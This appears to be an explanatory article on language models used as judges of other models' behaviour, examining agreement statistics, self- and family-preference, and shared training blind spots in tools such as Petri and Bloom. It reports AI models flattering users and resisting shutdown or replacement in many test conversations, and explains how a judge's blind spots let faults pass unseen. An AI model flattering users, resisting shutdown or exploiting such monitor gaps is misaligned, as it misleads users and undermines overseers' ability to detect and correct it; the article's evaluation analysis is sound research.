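# Language models as judges of AI behaviour, and the problem of judges that share their training with the model they grade

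## How one language model grades another

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. Their developers want to know whether the models flatter users, deceive them, take political sides or give in under pressure, which requires reading many conversations. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduced an open-source tool for testing model behaviour, describes the task as reading hundreds or thousands of records, many of them tens of thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). People read slowly, so developers use a second language model to read the records. A *model judge* is a language model prompted to score or compare the outputs of another model, called the *subject model*.

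The judge and the model it grades often come from the same developer. When Anthropic compared its own models with OpenAI's, a Claude-based judge assigned the scores, so in part of the exercise Claude was grading Claude. If the judge and the graded model learned the same bad habit from shared training, the judge may not count it as a fault.

### One transcript, start to finish

Suppose a user shows a chat assistant a plan for a home ice-delivery service. The plan assumes that a third of the town will subscribe in the first month, and it leaves out the cost of the vans. The assistant replies that the plan is remarkably well thought out. When the user mentions putting in all their savings, the assistant praises their business instinct and still doesn't mention the vans.

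The testing software saves the full exchange as a *transcript* with numbered messages. The judge receives the transcript and a *rubric*, the written criteria and scale. Here the rubric might define sycophancy as praise or agreement that the user's work does not deserve, scored from 1 (none) to 10 (severe). *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version of Anthropic's tool, lists "unprompted sycophancy" among 38 built-in scales of this kind.

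Anthropic's judge first quotes the relevant passages, then writes its summary and justification from those quotations. Anthropic found that the judge invented far fewer details this way, though that finding rests on its developers' impressions, not a count. For the ice plan, the judge might return an 8, citing message 2 for the unearned praise and message 4 for the failure to mention costs. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains that the message numbers let a person who doubts a score know where to look.

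The last step turns the score into a verdict. *Bloom*, a companion tool from Anthropic (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), counts a transcript as showing the behaviour when it scores 7 or more, and reports the share of transcripts that do. The ice plan scored 8, so it gets a flag. Anyone can check that the quoted praise occurs in message 2, but it is much harder to check whether the transcript deserves an 8 rather than a 4.

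### Scores, comparisons and the missing answer key

A judge can also compare two replies to the ice plan, perhaps from an old and a new version of the assistant, and pick the one that flatters less. This avoids having to define what an 8 means, but it only ranks the replies, and the better one may still be bad.

Factors unrelated to behaviour can affect both pairwise comparison and rubric scoring. An order effect is a change in the verdict caused by an option's position in the prompt. A length effect is extra credit given to a reply for being long. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison twice, with the replies swapped the second time, and declaring a tie or asking a person to judge if the verdict changes. Position also affects rubric scoring. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that judges tend to favour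 scores at particular positions in the rubric's list.

A deeper difficulty is deciding what the right verdict is. A calculator could show whether the assistant had added up the plan's costs correctly, but no such check exists for whether its praise was excessive. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) say that no value-free threshold exists at which praise becomes excessive, and that a school and a professional adviser could reasonably set the threshold in different places. They give the example of a child and a mathematics professor who both solve 5 + 5. The same warm congratulation suits the child but is absurd for the professor. Researchers therefore have to test a judge against people, who do not always agree.

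### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of transcripts on which two raters reach the same verdict. It runs high whenever the behaviour is rare. Take 100 transcripts, of which the judge flags 10 as sycophantic and a human reader also flags 10, with 5 of the flags falling on the same transcripts:

| | Human flags | Human does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
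| Judge does not flag | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 transcripts, or 90%. But two raters who each flagged 10 transcripts at random would agree nearly as often. Both would flag the same transcript 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.90 × 0.90), for a chance agreement of 82%. Cohen's kappa, the usual *chance-corrected agreement*, subtracts this:

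kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A judge that never flagged anything would also agree with this human on 90% of transcripts, but its kappa would be 0.

*Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) follows a common convention that calls kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". By this convention, the judge above has "moderate" agreement with the human even though it missed half of what the human flagged. Real evaluations also show gaps between percent agreement and kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a case with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), which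 tested models that are now old, reports 79% agreement with people for its two best judges, while kappas between people and models ranged from 0.34 to 0.44.

Kappa is also hard to interpret for rare behaviour, because a low value may rest on three or four transcripts. If a judge and a human each flag 2 transcripts in 100 and the flags do not overlap, they agree on 96% of the transcripts, but kappa is −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), on rule-breaking by coding agents, reports that one judge, Gemini-3-Flash, reached a kappa of 0.85 on file-reading violations but about −0.02 on a kind of violation that hardly ever occurred.

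For scores from 1 to 10, researchers often report a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which measures how closely two raters' scores agree on the order of the transcripts, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). Gupta and colleagues obtained 0.86 between Claude Opus 4.1 and human scores. This is high, but it comes from only 40 transcripts, and they had refined the judging prompt by looking at mistakes that Claude models made.

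Rank correlation does not show whether a judge is consistently too harsh. If a person scores four transcripts 3, 5, 7 and 8 and the judge scores them 5, 7, 9 and 10, the correlation is a perfect 1. But if a score of 7 or more flags a transcript, the person flags two and the judge flags three. *BenGER* (2026), which validates judges of German legal exam answers, reports several agreement measures side by side for this reason.

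All these figures should be compared with how well people agree with each other. People agree well when they grade the accuracy of answers, and *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a kappa of 0.801 between its human annotators as the baseline for judges. They agree less about excessive praise. Two researchers on Vennemeyer and colleagues' team reached 0.742 with each other. Two schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years of teaching experience and no training in the team's method, reached 0.581 with each other and averaged 0.454 with the researchers. A judge that scored 0.454 against the researchers would therefore match them as well as these experienced teachers did.

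The plain model judge in that work, GPT-5.4 with access to the whole conversation, was mediocre. Its scores put a randomly chosen excessive reply and a randomly chosen acceptable one in the right order about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The team's own method first measures how much praise a reply contains, then estimates how much the user's contribution warranted. It scored 92% against the researchers' labels, which the team used to fit it, and 84% against the teachers' labels, which the team held out. Since that method also uses a language model to detect praise, some of the plain judge's weakness probably came from the vagueness of the question it was given.

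### Four ways to get a score wrong

A judge's grades can differ from those of careful readers for several reasons, which call for different remedies. *Random noise* is variation between repeated runs on the same transcript. A *constant offset* is equal harshness or leniency towards all authors. A *preference for particular authors* is extra credit that depends on who wrote the text. It is called *self-preference* when a judge grades its own output higher than the quality earns, and *family preference* when the extra credit goes to a related model. An *error shared with the subject* occurs when a judge doesn't count something as a fault because it has the same habit as the model it is grading.

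Say that careful readers would settle on 7 for the ice-plan transcript, and that someone runs the judge five times:

| What is wrong with the judge | Five runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 6, 8, 7, 6, 8 | 7 |
| Noise, plus a constant offset of +2 | 8, 10, 9, 8, 10 | 9 |
| Noise, plus an author preference worth −1 | 5, 7, 6, 5, 7 | 6 |
| Noise, plus a shared error worth −3 | 3, 5, 4, 3, 5 | 4 |

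Averaging over many runs brings the noisy judge's score to the right answer. It doesn't help the other judges, because the same error is added to every run and stays in the mean. Over a thousand runs, the last judge's mean score would settle very close to 4, and the transcript would never be flagged.

Repeatability is weak evidence of accuracy. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score 50 transcripts five times each, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably. Claude was therefore the less noisy judge, but its scores may still have been wrong.

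An offset doesn't affect comparisons between models. If a judge adds 2 to every score, two models that careful readers score 7 and 4 get 9 and 6, and the difference is still 3. This is a good reason for Meridian Labs' advice to look at differences between runs rather than absolute scores. The advice fails for the last two errors in the table, at least when only one of the models being compared belongs to the judge's family, because the error then affects only one of the two scores.

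Those two errors are also hard to tell apart, because they can produce identical scores. An author preference depends on who wrote the text, which the judge may recognise from a name or a style. With a shared error, the judge would let the same compliment pass even if a person had written it, because the error depends on the behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did, which favouritism and a shared blind spot would explain equally well.

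### What judge and subject can share

Developers train a model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text, which teaches it language and most of its knowledge. In *post-training*, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example answers and rewarding the kinds of replies that human raters or other models prefer. If those raters prefer replies that open with a compliment, the model learns to open with one, and so does a second model trained on the same ratings. If developers then use the second model as a judge, it may treat the compliment as ordinary politeness rather than a fault.

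A *model family* is a set of models from one developer that share data, training methods or a parent model (an earlier model they derive from). A *shared training artefact* is a habit, taste or blind spot that the judge and the model it grades both acquired from those sources. Much of what they share does no harm. For example, both learn from training that a delivery business needs vans, and a judge without such knowledge would be useless.

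Models from different developers can still have similar training. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, point to overlapping pretraining text, similar post-training procedures and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Any of these can produce *correlated errors*, mistakes that two models make on the same items more often than expected by chance. Two judges may therefore agree because they made the same mistake. Across 18 models from six families, Kuai and colleagues found joint failures beyond what the difficulty of the questions explained. Their test needs questions with checkable answers, so nobody can run it directly on sycophancy.

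How much shared training affects a judge's verdicts has to be measured, and the effect is easy to overstate. In an experiment with stories, *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges favoured models from their own family only slightly, though Garg worries that a judge built on the subject's base model may share its values and blind spots.

### Three views

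Some people argue that model judges are good enough because people also disagree about sycophancy. In their view, if a judge's ratings agree with human ratings about as well as one person's agree with another's, its speed and low cost are reason enough to use it.

Others would exclude models in the subject's family from the grading, or at least have judges from other families outnumber them. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complained that most of Anthropic's published safety report on that model was Claude evaluating Claude. In its first published Petri tests, Anthropic had five models score every transcript and averaged the results to limit the bias of any single judge. Two of the judges were Claude models, two were from OpenAI and one was from Google. Researchers call such a group a *judge panel*.

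The third view is that independent people must set the standard, because how much praise is too much is a value judgement. Models may then apply that standard at scale.

Experiments could settle much of the disagreement. If judges give their own family no extra credit when the quality of the text is held fixed, much of the case against them fails. If they do give extra credit because they know who the author is, *blinded judging*, which removes the author's name, might correct the bias. It would not correct a bias toward habits that remain in the text. Outside judges help only to the extent that their errors differ from those of the subject's family. Meeting the demand for human raters would cost far less if an *anchor set*, a sample of transcripts rated by people, were enough to expose and correct a judge's errors on the rest.

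## The case that model judges are good enough

People who think model judges are good enough first point to the amount of reading involved. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that Anthropic's automated behavioural audit of the model, run before its release in September 2026, covered thousands of simulated scenarios. If each scenario leaves a transcript of 30,000 tokens, or about 22,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute needs about an hour and a half to read one. Reading 2,000 transcripts would take that person about a year and a half of full-time work. People could read a sample instead, but samples often miss rare behaviour. If a model deceives the user in one conversation out of 500, a random sample of 100 conversations will include no deception about 82% of the time.

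A judge also applies the same rubric to the last transcript as to the first. In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical advice, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, for example that the reply should tell the user to call an ambulance. A model judge decides whether the reply meets each one. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of these conversations to Japanese medicine. Its main judge was Qwen3.8-27B, a model that anyone can download and run, which produced about 110,000 verdicts in roughly fifteen hours on a single graphics card. When it graded the same replies on the same criteria again, 7.3% of its verdicts changed. Two physicians who graded the same reply disagreed on 24.4% of the criteria. The gap is large, although the figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the first compares a judge with itself and the second compares two people.

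Other people can also repeat a model's grading for less money than it would take to reassemble OpenAI's physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?*, a 2026 evaluation of the medical answers in Google's search results, reran OpenAI's check on its judge with 3,000 items from OpenAI's data and reported a score of 0.707, close to the 0.709 that OpenAI had published.

### Do judges agree with people as well as people do?

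None of this helps if the verdicts are wrong. The usual evidence that they are right is a comparison between how often a judge agrees with people and how often people agree with each other.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, set the pattern. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, called MT-Bench, and collected answers from six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 compared the same pairs, and in a separate run it scored each answer on its own. The agreement rates were:

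| | GPT-4 comparing pairs, with people | GPT-4 scoring single answers, with people | People with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, ties left out | 85% | 85% | 81% |
| Second turn, ties left out | 85% | 84% | 82% |
| First turn, ties counted | 66% | 60% | 63% |
| Second turn, ties counted | 66% | 59% | 67% |

Guessing would give 50% in the upper two rows and 33% in the lower two.

The upper rows became the standard citation for the claim that model judges match people. But they exclude ties, and Zheng and colleagues counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places. This removed more than a third of GPT-4's votes, probably the hard cases. With ties included, GPT-4's lead over people mostly disappears. When it scored answers one at a time, which is closer to how a behavioural audit works, it fell 3 points behind people on the first turn and 8 on the second. Agreement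 also rose with the gap in quality between the two models, from 70% when they were similar to nearly 100% when one was clearly better.

When voters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgement. The voters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. A defender of model judges will say that GPT-4 had noticed something the voters missed. It may just have been persuasive, and we can't tell which from the vote changes alone.

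MT-Bench measured helpfulness, using models that are now very old. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had largely neglected safety, but they expected the same method to work for safety with a different prompt.

Medicine is a harder test, because the human raters are experts and the criteria are specific. OpenAI compared its HealthBench judge, GPT-4.1, with 60,896 physician verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement between the model and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between physicians. The judge's published score of 0.709 is a macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" is high only if the judge finds most of the criteria that physicians marked as met and seldom marks others as met. Like kappa, macro-F1 is low for a judge that always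 gives the more common verdict. A judge that answered "met" every time would agree with 77% of the physicians' verdicts but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

Borgohain and Mariathas also examined why the physicians disagreed, which happened in 22.5% of cases. Differences between individual physicians, such as some being stricter than others, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%. Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies but split over borderline ones. Missing context in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, but explained only about 3% of the variation. Defenders of model judges can fairly argue that if competent physicians disagree over a borderline reply for reasons nobody can identify, it makes little sense to fault a model judge for failing to match one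 of them.

Later checks use stronger judges. Hisada and colleagues tested nine configurations of 2026 models from four developers, and all nine scored between 0.795 and 0.851 on the same measure. Two physicians scored 0.756 with each other, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the judges' scores because the reference labels were different. The judges were compared with labels that a review group had settled after the two physicians graded separately, and settled labels contain less noise than one physician's verdicts. Against those same labels, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any judge, though their scores are inflated because their own verdicts went into the labels. On 52 conversations for which OpenAI's original physician verdicts exist, judges working in English scored 0.667 to 0.674, below the 0.728 that those physicians reached with each other.

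So "as well as people" is roughly right, and whether it is exactly right depends on which human figure one uses. Data from more physicians would help settle that figure. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compares a group of 90 physicians with a group of 45 over 82,500 matched verdicts and reports substantial but uneven agreement. OpenAI has also kept physicians involved in its April 2026 follow-up, HealthBench Professional. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, describes the benchmark's physician-written conversations and several levels of physician scoring.

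### Judging behaviour

The check on Bloom, Anthropic's tool for measuring a single behaviour, is closer to the grading of flattery and deception. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had 11 candidate judges score the same transcripts. Anthropic gives these rank correlations with the human scores:

| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.856 |
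| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.747 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.698 |
| GPT-5 | 0.468 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 0.273 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 0.234 |

With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.856 runs from about 0.73 to 0.92 by the usual approximation. That range is still well above GPT-5's score, though Claude probably leads partly because the team tuned the prompt on its mistakes. The people who built the tool also produced the only set of human labels, so the check doesn't measure how well two people would have agreed on these transcripts.

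Gupta and colleagues sorted the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10), and found that Opus 4.1 and the human labels matched most consistently in the low and high groups. In the few cases where one score was low and the other high, they found no systematic error. Some of those transcripts were full of jargon, and others showed borderline behaviour that one could read either way. Bloom can also report average scores, but its main figure is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, which depends most on agreement at the ends of the scale. This is a good defence of the judge when the behaviour is sabotage, but a weaker one for excessive praise, much of which is borderline. Careful readers would give the ice-delivery transcript a 7, so a judge that scored it one point lower would leave it out of the count.

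Gupta and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They gave a Claude model instructions to show a quirk, such as flattering the user or treating objects as having moral worth, and hid those instructions from the judge. For nine of ten quirks, Bloom measured clearly higher rates in the altered model than in the ordinary one. The exception was self-promotion, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model did promote itself about as often as the altered one, so Bloom's result was correct.

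This shows that the judge can detect heavy flattery. It doesn't test for a shared training artefact, because the quirk came from an instruction that the judge never received. A judge could detect prompted flattery and still pass the everyday level of flattery that both models learned in training.

The Bloom results count against the simplest suspicion, that a Claude judge always passes Claude models. Any bias the judge had was not strong enough to hide a poor result for a Claude model or good results for its competitors. The judge, Claude Opus 4.1, rated Claude models best overall among 16 models, as a sceptic would expect. But it also found that Opus 4.1 itself resisted shutdown or replacement in 85% of test conversations, close to the 87% it found for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found the same behaviour in 7% of conversations with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, slightly better than the 10% for Claude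 Opus 4.5. It also found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, went along with users' delusions only 2% of the time.

### How much rests on the scores

Developers now base public claims on such tests. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it cited its automated alignment assessment to say that misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. In September it called the automated audit "the most comprehensive alignment test we run" and reported that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model to date. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one model under two names with different safeguards. According to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, the company said the model did as well as recent versions or better on most alignment measures.

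Anthropic has evidence besides the audit, and people still make the final decision. Outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. In the safety report for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which were things models had done rather than audit scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 keeps the estimate at "low". thezvi complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's decisions on its formal risk categories still come down to "vibes" once the data are in. A defender of model judges might find that somewhat reassuring, since it means no judge's score settles the matter automatically.

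### How a good average can hide a bad error

Defenders of model judges infer from the agreement figures that a judge can stand in for a human reader. The inference fails if the judge's mistakes are concentrated in one kind of case.

Imagine an audit of 1,000 transcripts, 200 from each of five developers' models. The models are equally sycophantic, and careful readers would flag 40 transcripts from each. The judge is from the same family as one of the five models. It misses 25 of the 40 transcripts from that model, but only 5 of the 40 from each of the others. It also wrongly flags 5 transcripts from each of the five models.

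| | Transcripts | Readers flag | Judge flags | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four other families | 800 | 160 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 95% | 0.84 |
| Judge's own family | 200 | 40 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 85% | 0.42 |
| All together | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 180 (18%) | 93% | 0.77 |

An overall kappa of 0.77 is respectable. If two people reached 0.75 with each other, this judge would pass the test of agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other. Yet its scores would make its own model family look half as sycophantic as every competitor, even though all of them are equally sycophantic.

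A second human reader with the same kappa would probably distort the results less. If human disagreement on sycophancy resembles what Borgohain and Mariathas found among physicians, it mostly varies from case to case. Such mistakes would affect all five developers and largely cancel out over 200 transcripts, whereas the judge's 25 misses all skew the results in the same direction.

A small validation set would hardly reveal the problem. Forty transcripts drawn in the same proportions would include 8 from the judge's family, with one or two real faults among them. The judge would miss about one, which is too few to support a conclusion. Bloom's 40 transcripts also had to cover 12 behaviours, so each behaviour had only three or four.

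The same thing happens when the error affects one behaviour. Suppose a judge scores 38 behaviours, as Anthropic's Petri tool does by default, and a shared blind spot lowers the sycophancy score by 3 points. The average over all 38 falls by 3/38, or less than 0.1 points.

The MT-Bench results contained a hint that judges may favour their own answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, but it gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. Zheng and colleagues called the possible effect "self-enhancement bias" but did not claim to have found it, because the data were limited, both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They added that a controlled test is difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

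*JudgeBench* (2024), which used questions with checkable answers, also found that judges' accuracy varied by subject. One GPT-4o judge ranged from 50.65% to 75% correct depending on the category; guessing would give 50%.

Hisada and colleagues found that correcting faults in the rubric, not the judge, changed many verdicts but left the ranking of models similar. They had a model translate the HealthBench criteria into Japanese without adapting them. In a conversation about chest pain, one criterion then required the reply to name Brazil's emergency numbers. None of 54 replies met it, but 48 did once the criterion named Japan's number (119) instead. Across all the conversations that stayed the same, 17.7% of the verdicts on reworded criteria flipped, compared with 7.3% on a simple rerun. The two versions of the criteria still ranked the 18 models in a similar order, with a rank correlation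 of 0.82 (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1), so the leaderboard alone would have given no reason to check the rubric.

### What defenders can reply

Defenders respond to the five-developer example by arguing that developers seldom need the true rate of sycophancy, only whether the new model is better than the last one. If a judge catches only half the sycophantic responses from models in its own family, and the true rate falls from 20% to 10%, the measured rate will fall from 10% to 5%, which still correctly shows an improvement. Most of Anthropic's launch claims compare one Claude model with another, so consistent leniency towards Claude would do them little harm.

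Some evidence suggests that comparisons between models are more stable than absolute scores. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how strongly they favoured themselves when choosing between options, then repeated the ranking under different settings. They measured its stability with Kendall's W, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no consistency. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluating model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased almost every time, while the order of the other three changed.

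This argument holds only if the judge is equally lenient towards both models, and a judge that misses one kind of fault won't be. Suppose the old model flatters crudely in 10% of conversations, which the judge catches, and opens with a polite but undeserved compliment in another 10%, which it misses. The new model flatters crudely in 5% and politely in another 20%. Sycophancy has risen from 20% to 25%, but the rate the judge measures has fallen from 10% to 5%. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until the judge's score improves could easily get this result, because the adjustments only remove faults the judge detects.

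The other reply is that the judge flags transcripts for a person to read, and the reader makes the final decision. This is a sensible division of labour. In the example with five developers, it cuts the reading from 1,000 transcripts to 180 and corrects every false alarm. It does nothing about the faults the judge missed, since those transcripts never reach a reader. Once readers had thrown out the 25 wrong flags, the confirmed fault rate would be 7.5% for the judge's own family and 17.5% for the others, widening the gap from twofold to 2.3 times.

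Reading a sample of the transcripts that the judge passed would quickly expose the error. In the judge's own family, 25 of the 180 passed transcripts (14%) contain a fault, compared with 20 of 640 (3%) in the other families. Someone who read 50 from each group would expect to find about seven faulty transcripts in the first and one or two in the second.

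## The case for judges from other developers

According to thezvi's post on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude did most of the testing in Anthropic's safety report "with minimal or no supervision from humans". The post quotes Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes on AI policy, who pointed out that Anthropic, short of time, had also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. It also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge. He said that Anthropic was "marking their own homework", and he included a survey of Anthropic's employees in that criticism.

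A company that grades its own product has a motive to be lenient, whichever model reads the transcripts. Wildeford's remedy is independent evaluators with real authority. Even if everyone at Anthropic were scrupulous, a Claude judge might still give Claude's text extra credit, or miss a fault because it has the same habit. Switching to a judge from another developer addresses only this second concern, but the switch is easy to make. In Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, it means changing one setting.

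OpenAI's and Google's models learned from different human raters than Claude did, so they have a better chance of noticing a habit that Claude's raters rewarded. But using them as judges helps only if they score Claude differently than Claude judges do, and if their scores are closer to those careful readers would give. Anthropic has published two checks relevant to the first condition. Neither compares the judges' scores with human ratings of the same text, so they don't test the second.

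### Five models grade the same transcripts

Petri tests a subject in simulated conversations. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences, such as a patient who believes their doctor is poisoning them through an intravenous drip. A model called the *auditor* plays the patient and makes up whatever else the subject sees, like files or search results. The judge then scores the transcript.

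For the first published results, in October 2025, Anthropic used the same five models as auditors and judges: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, o4-mini (a smaller OpenAI model) and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This gave 25 pairings of auditor and judge. Each auditor ran each subject through 111 scenarios, producing 555 transcripts per subject. All five judges scored every transcript, giving each subject 2,775 scores on each scale. Because the judges read identical transcripts, any difference between their scores comes from the judges themselves.

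On the scale for misaligned behaviour, the two Claude judges had the highest rank correlation of any pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated fairly well with both the Claude judges and the OpenAI judges. Shared training would produce this pattern, but so might the prompt, which Anthropic had tuned for Claude Opus 4.1. A prompt that suits one Claude model probably suits another. Noise also limits how high these correlations can be. In preliminary experiments, when a judge scored the same transcripts twice, its two sets of scores correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85.

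GPT-5's scores are more direct evidence of family preference. It rated three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini) as less misaligned than the other judges did, but was closer to the other judges on other developers' models. A generally lenient judge would have been lenient to all of them. Anthropic describes this as slight evidence of bias, and the caution is reasonable, because the scores show only that the judges disagree, not which of them is right. If GPT-5 gives an OpenAI transcript a 4 and the others give it a 6, the chart looks the same whether careful readers would give it a 4 or a 6.

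This result complicates the case for replacing Claude with GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5's leniency towards OpenAI's models wouldn't distort a comparison of two Claude models, but it would distort a comparison of Claude with GPT. In that comparison, switching judges may introduce a bias as large as the one it removes.

The fifth judge, o4-mini, tended to score transcripts as either 1 or 10, and it underrated the worrying ones compared with other judges. Anthropic advises against using o4-mini alone, but says a prompt tuned for it might help. Such extreme scores have an outsized effect on a panel's average. If the other four judges give a transcript a 5, the mean is 4.2 when o4-mini gives it a 1 and 6 when o4-mini gives it a 10.

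Averaged over all the pairings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results. Anthropic and OpenAI each had two judges on the panel, so favouritism could have helped their models. If every judge favoured its own developer's models by taking one point off their scores, average scores would fall by 0.4 points for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, by 0.2 for Google's, and not at all for those of xAI, which had no judge. But this kind of favouritism can't explain the whole result, because Sonnet 4.5's score for helping users do harm was about half that of earlier Claude models, which would have had the same advantage.

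The tests in Anthropic's next release, *Petri 2.0* (2026), used one judge from each of three developers: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. With 181 scenarios and two auditors, each model tested received 1,086 scores on each scale. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored best. Their developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had also led the earlier tests, when each supplied two fifths of the judges rather than a third.

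An outside model can also help as the auditor, because no judge can score a fault that never comes up in the conversation. In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 seemed better than the other auditors at drawing misbehaviour out of Claude's Sonnet models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less reliable in the role. It behaved as though it were the subject in about 10% of transcripts, and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%.

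### Claude as the grader of political even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) comes closer to what the critics object to, because a single Claude model did all the grading. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of help from opposite sides. For example, one might ask for an argument about Democratic healthcare policy and the other for an argument about Republican healthcare policy. A model is even-handed if it helps both sides equally well.

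Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the two replies and chose one of three verdicts: the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. The project's public repository, Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, explains how a verdict becomes a score. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Anthropic took the probability of the answer "similarly helpful" and counted the pair as even-handed if it was above 0.5. The share of such pairs was the model's score:

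| Model | Developer | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the grader) | Anthropic | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% |

The grader placed itself fourth of six, behind two competitors, although the top four are too close for their order to mean much. A grader that simply favoured itself would be unlikely to produce these results.

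A shared standard is harder to rule out. Anthropic wrote the rubric, and since early 2024 it has also rewarded Claude in training for answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. The rubric, the grader and two of the six subjects therefore all reflect one company's idea of fairness. The comparison was also uneven in a way that a different judge would not correct. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's system prompt, standing instructions that include a request for political balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt.

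To check the grader, Anthropic took the replies to 250 of the prompts from each model and had Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 grade them as well:

| Agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on even-handedness | 94% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Correlation of models' scores: even-handedness | above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Correlation of models' scores: mention of opposing views | 0.89 | 0.76 |
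| Correlation of models' scores: refusals | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Human raters who did a similar comparison agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Anthropic concluded that models, even from different developers, are much more consistent than they are, and that its results did not depend strongly on the choice of grader.

The 92%, 94% and 85% figures appear in both the announcement and the repository, but only the repository gives the kappas, which are less reassuring. In the first row, GPT-5 agrees with Sonnet almost as often as Opus does, at 92% against 94%. However, most pairs are even-handed, so judges would often agree by chance. For GPT-5 and Sonnet, 92% agreement and a kappa of 0.55 imply chance agreement of (0.92 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 82%. Their verdicts therefore cover a little over half the distance between chance and perfect agreement, while those of the two Claude models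 cover about three quarters. The Claude models are also closer to each other in every other row, as they were in Petri.
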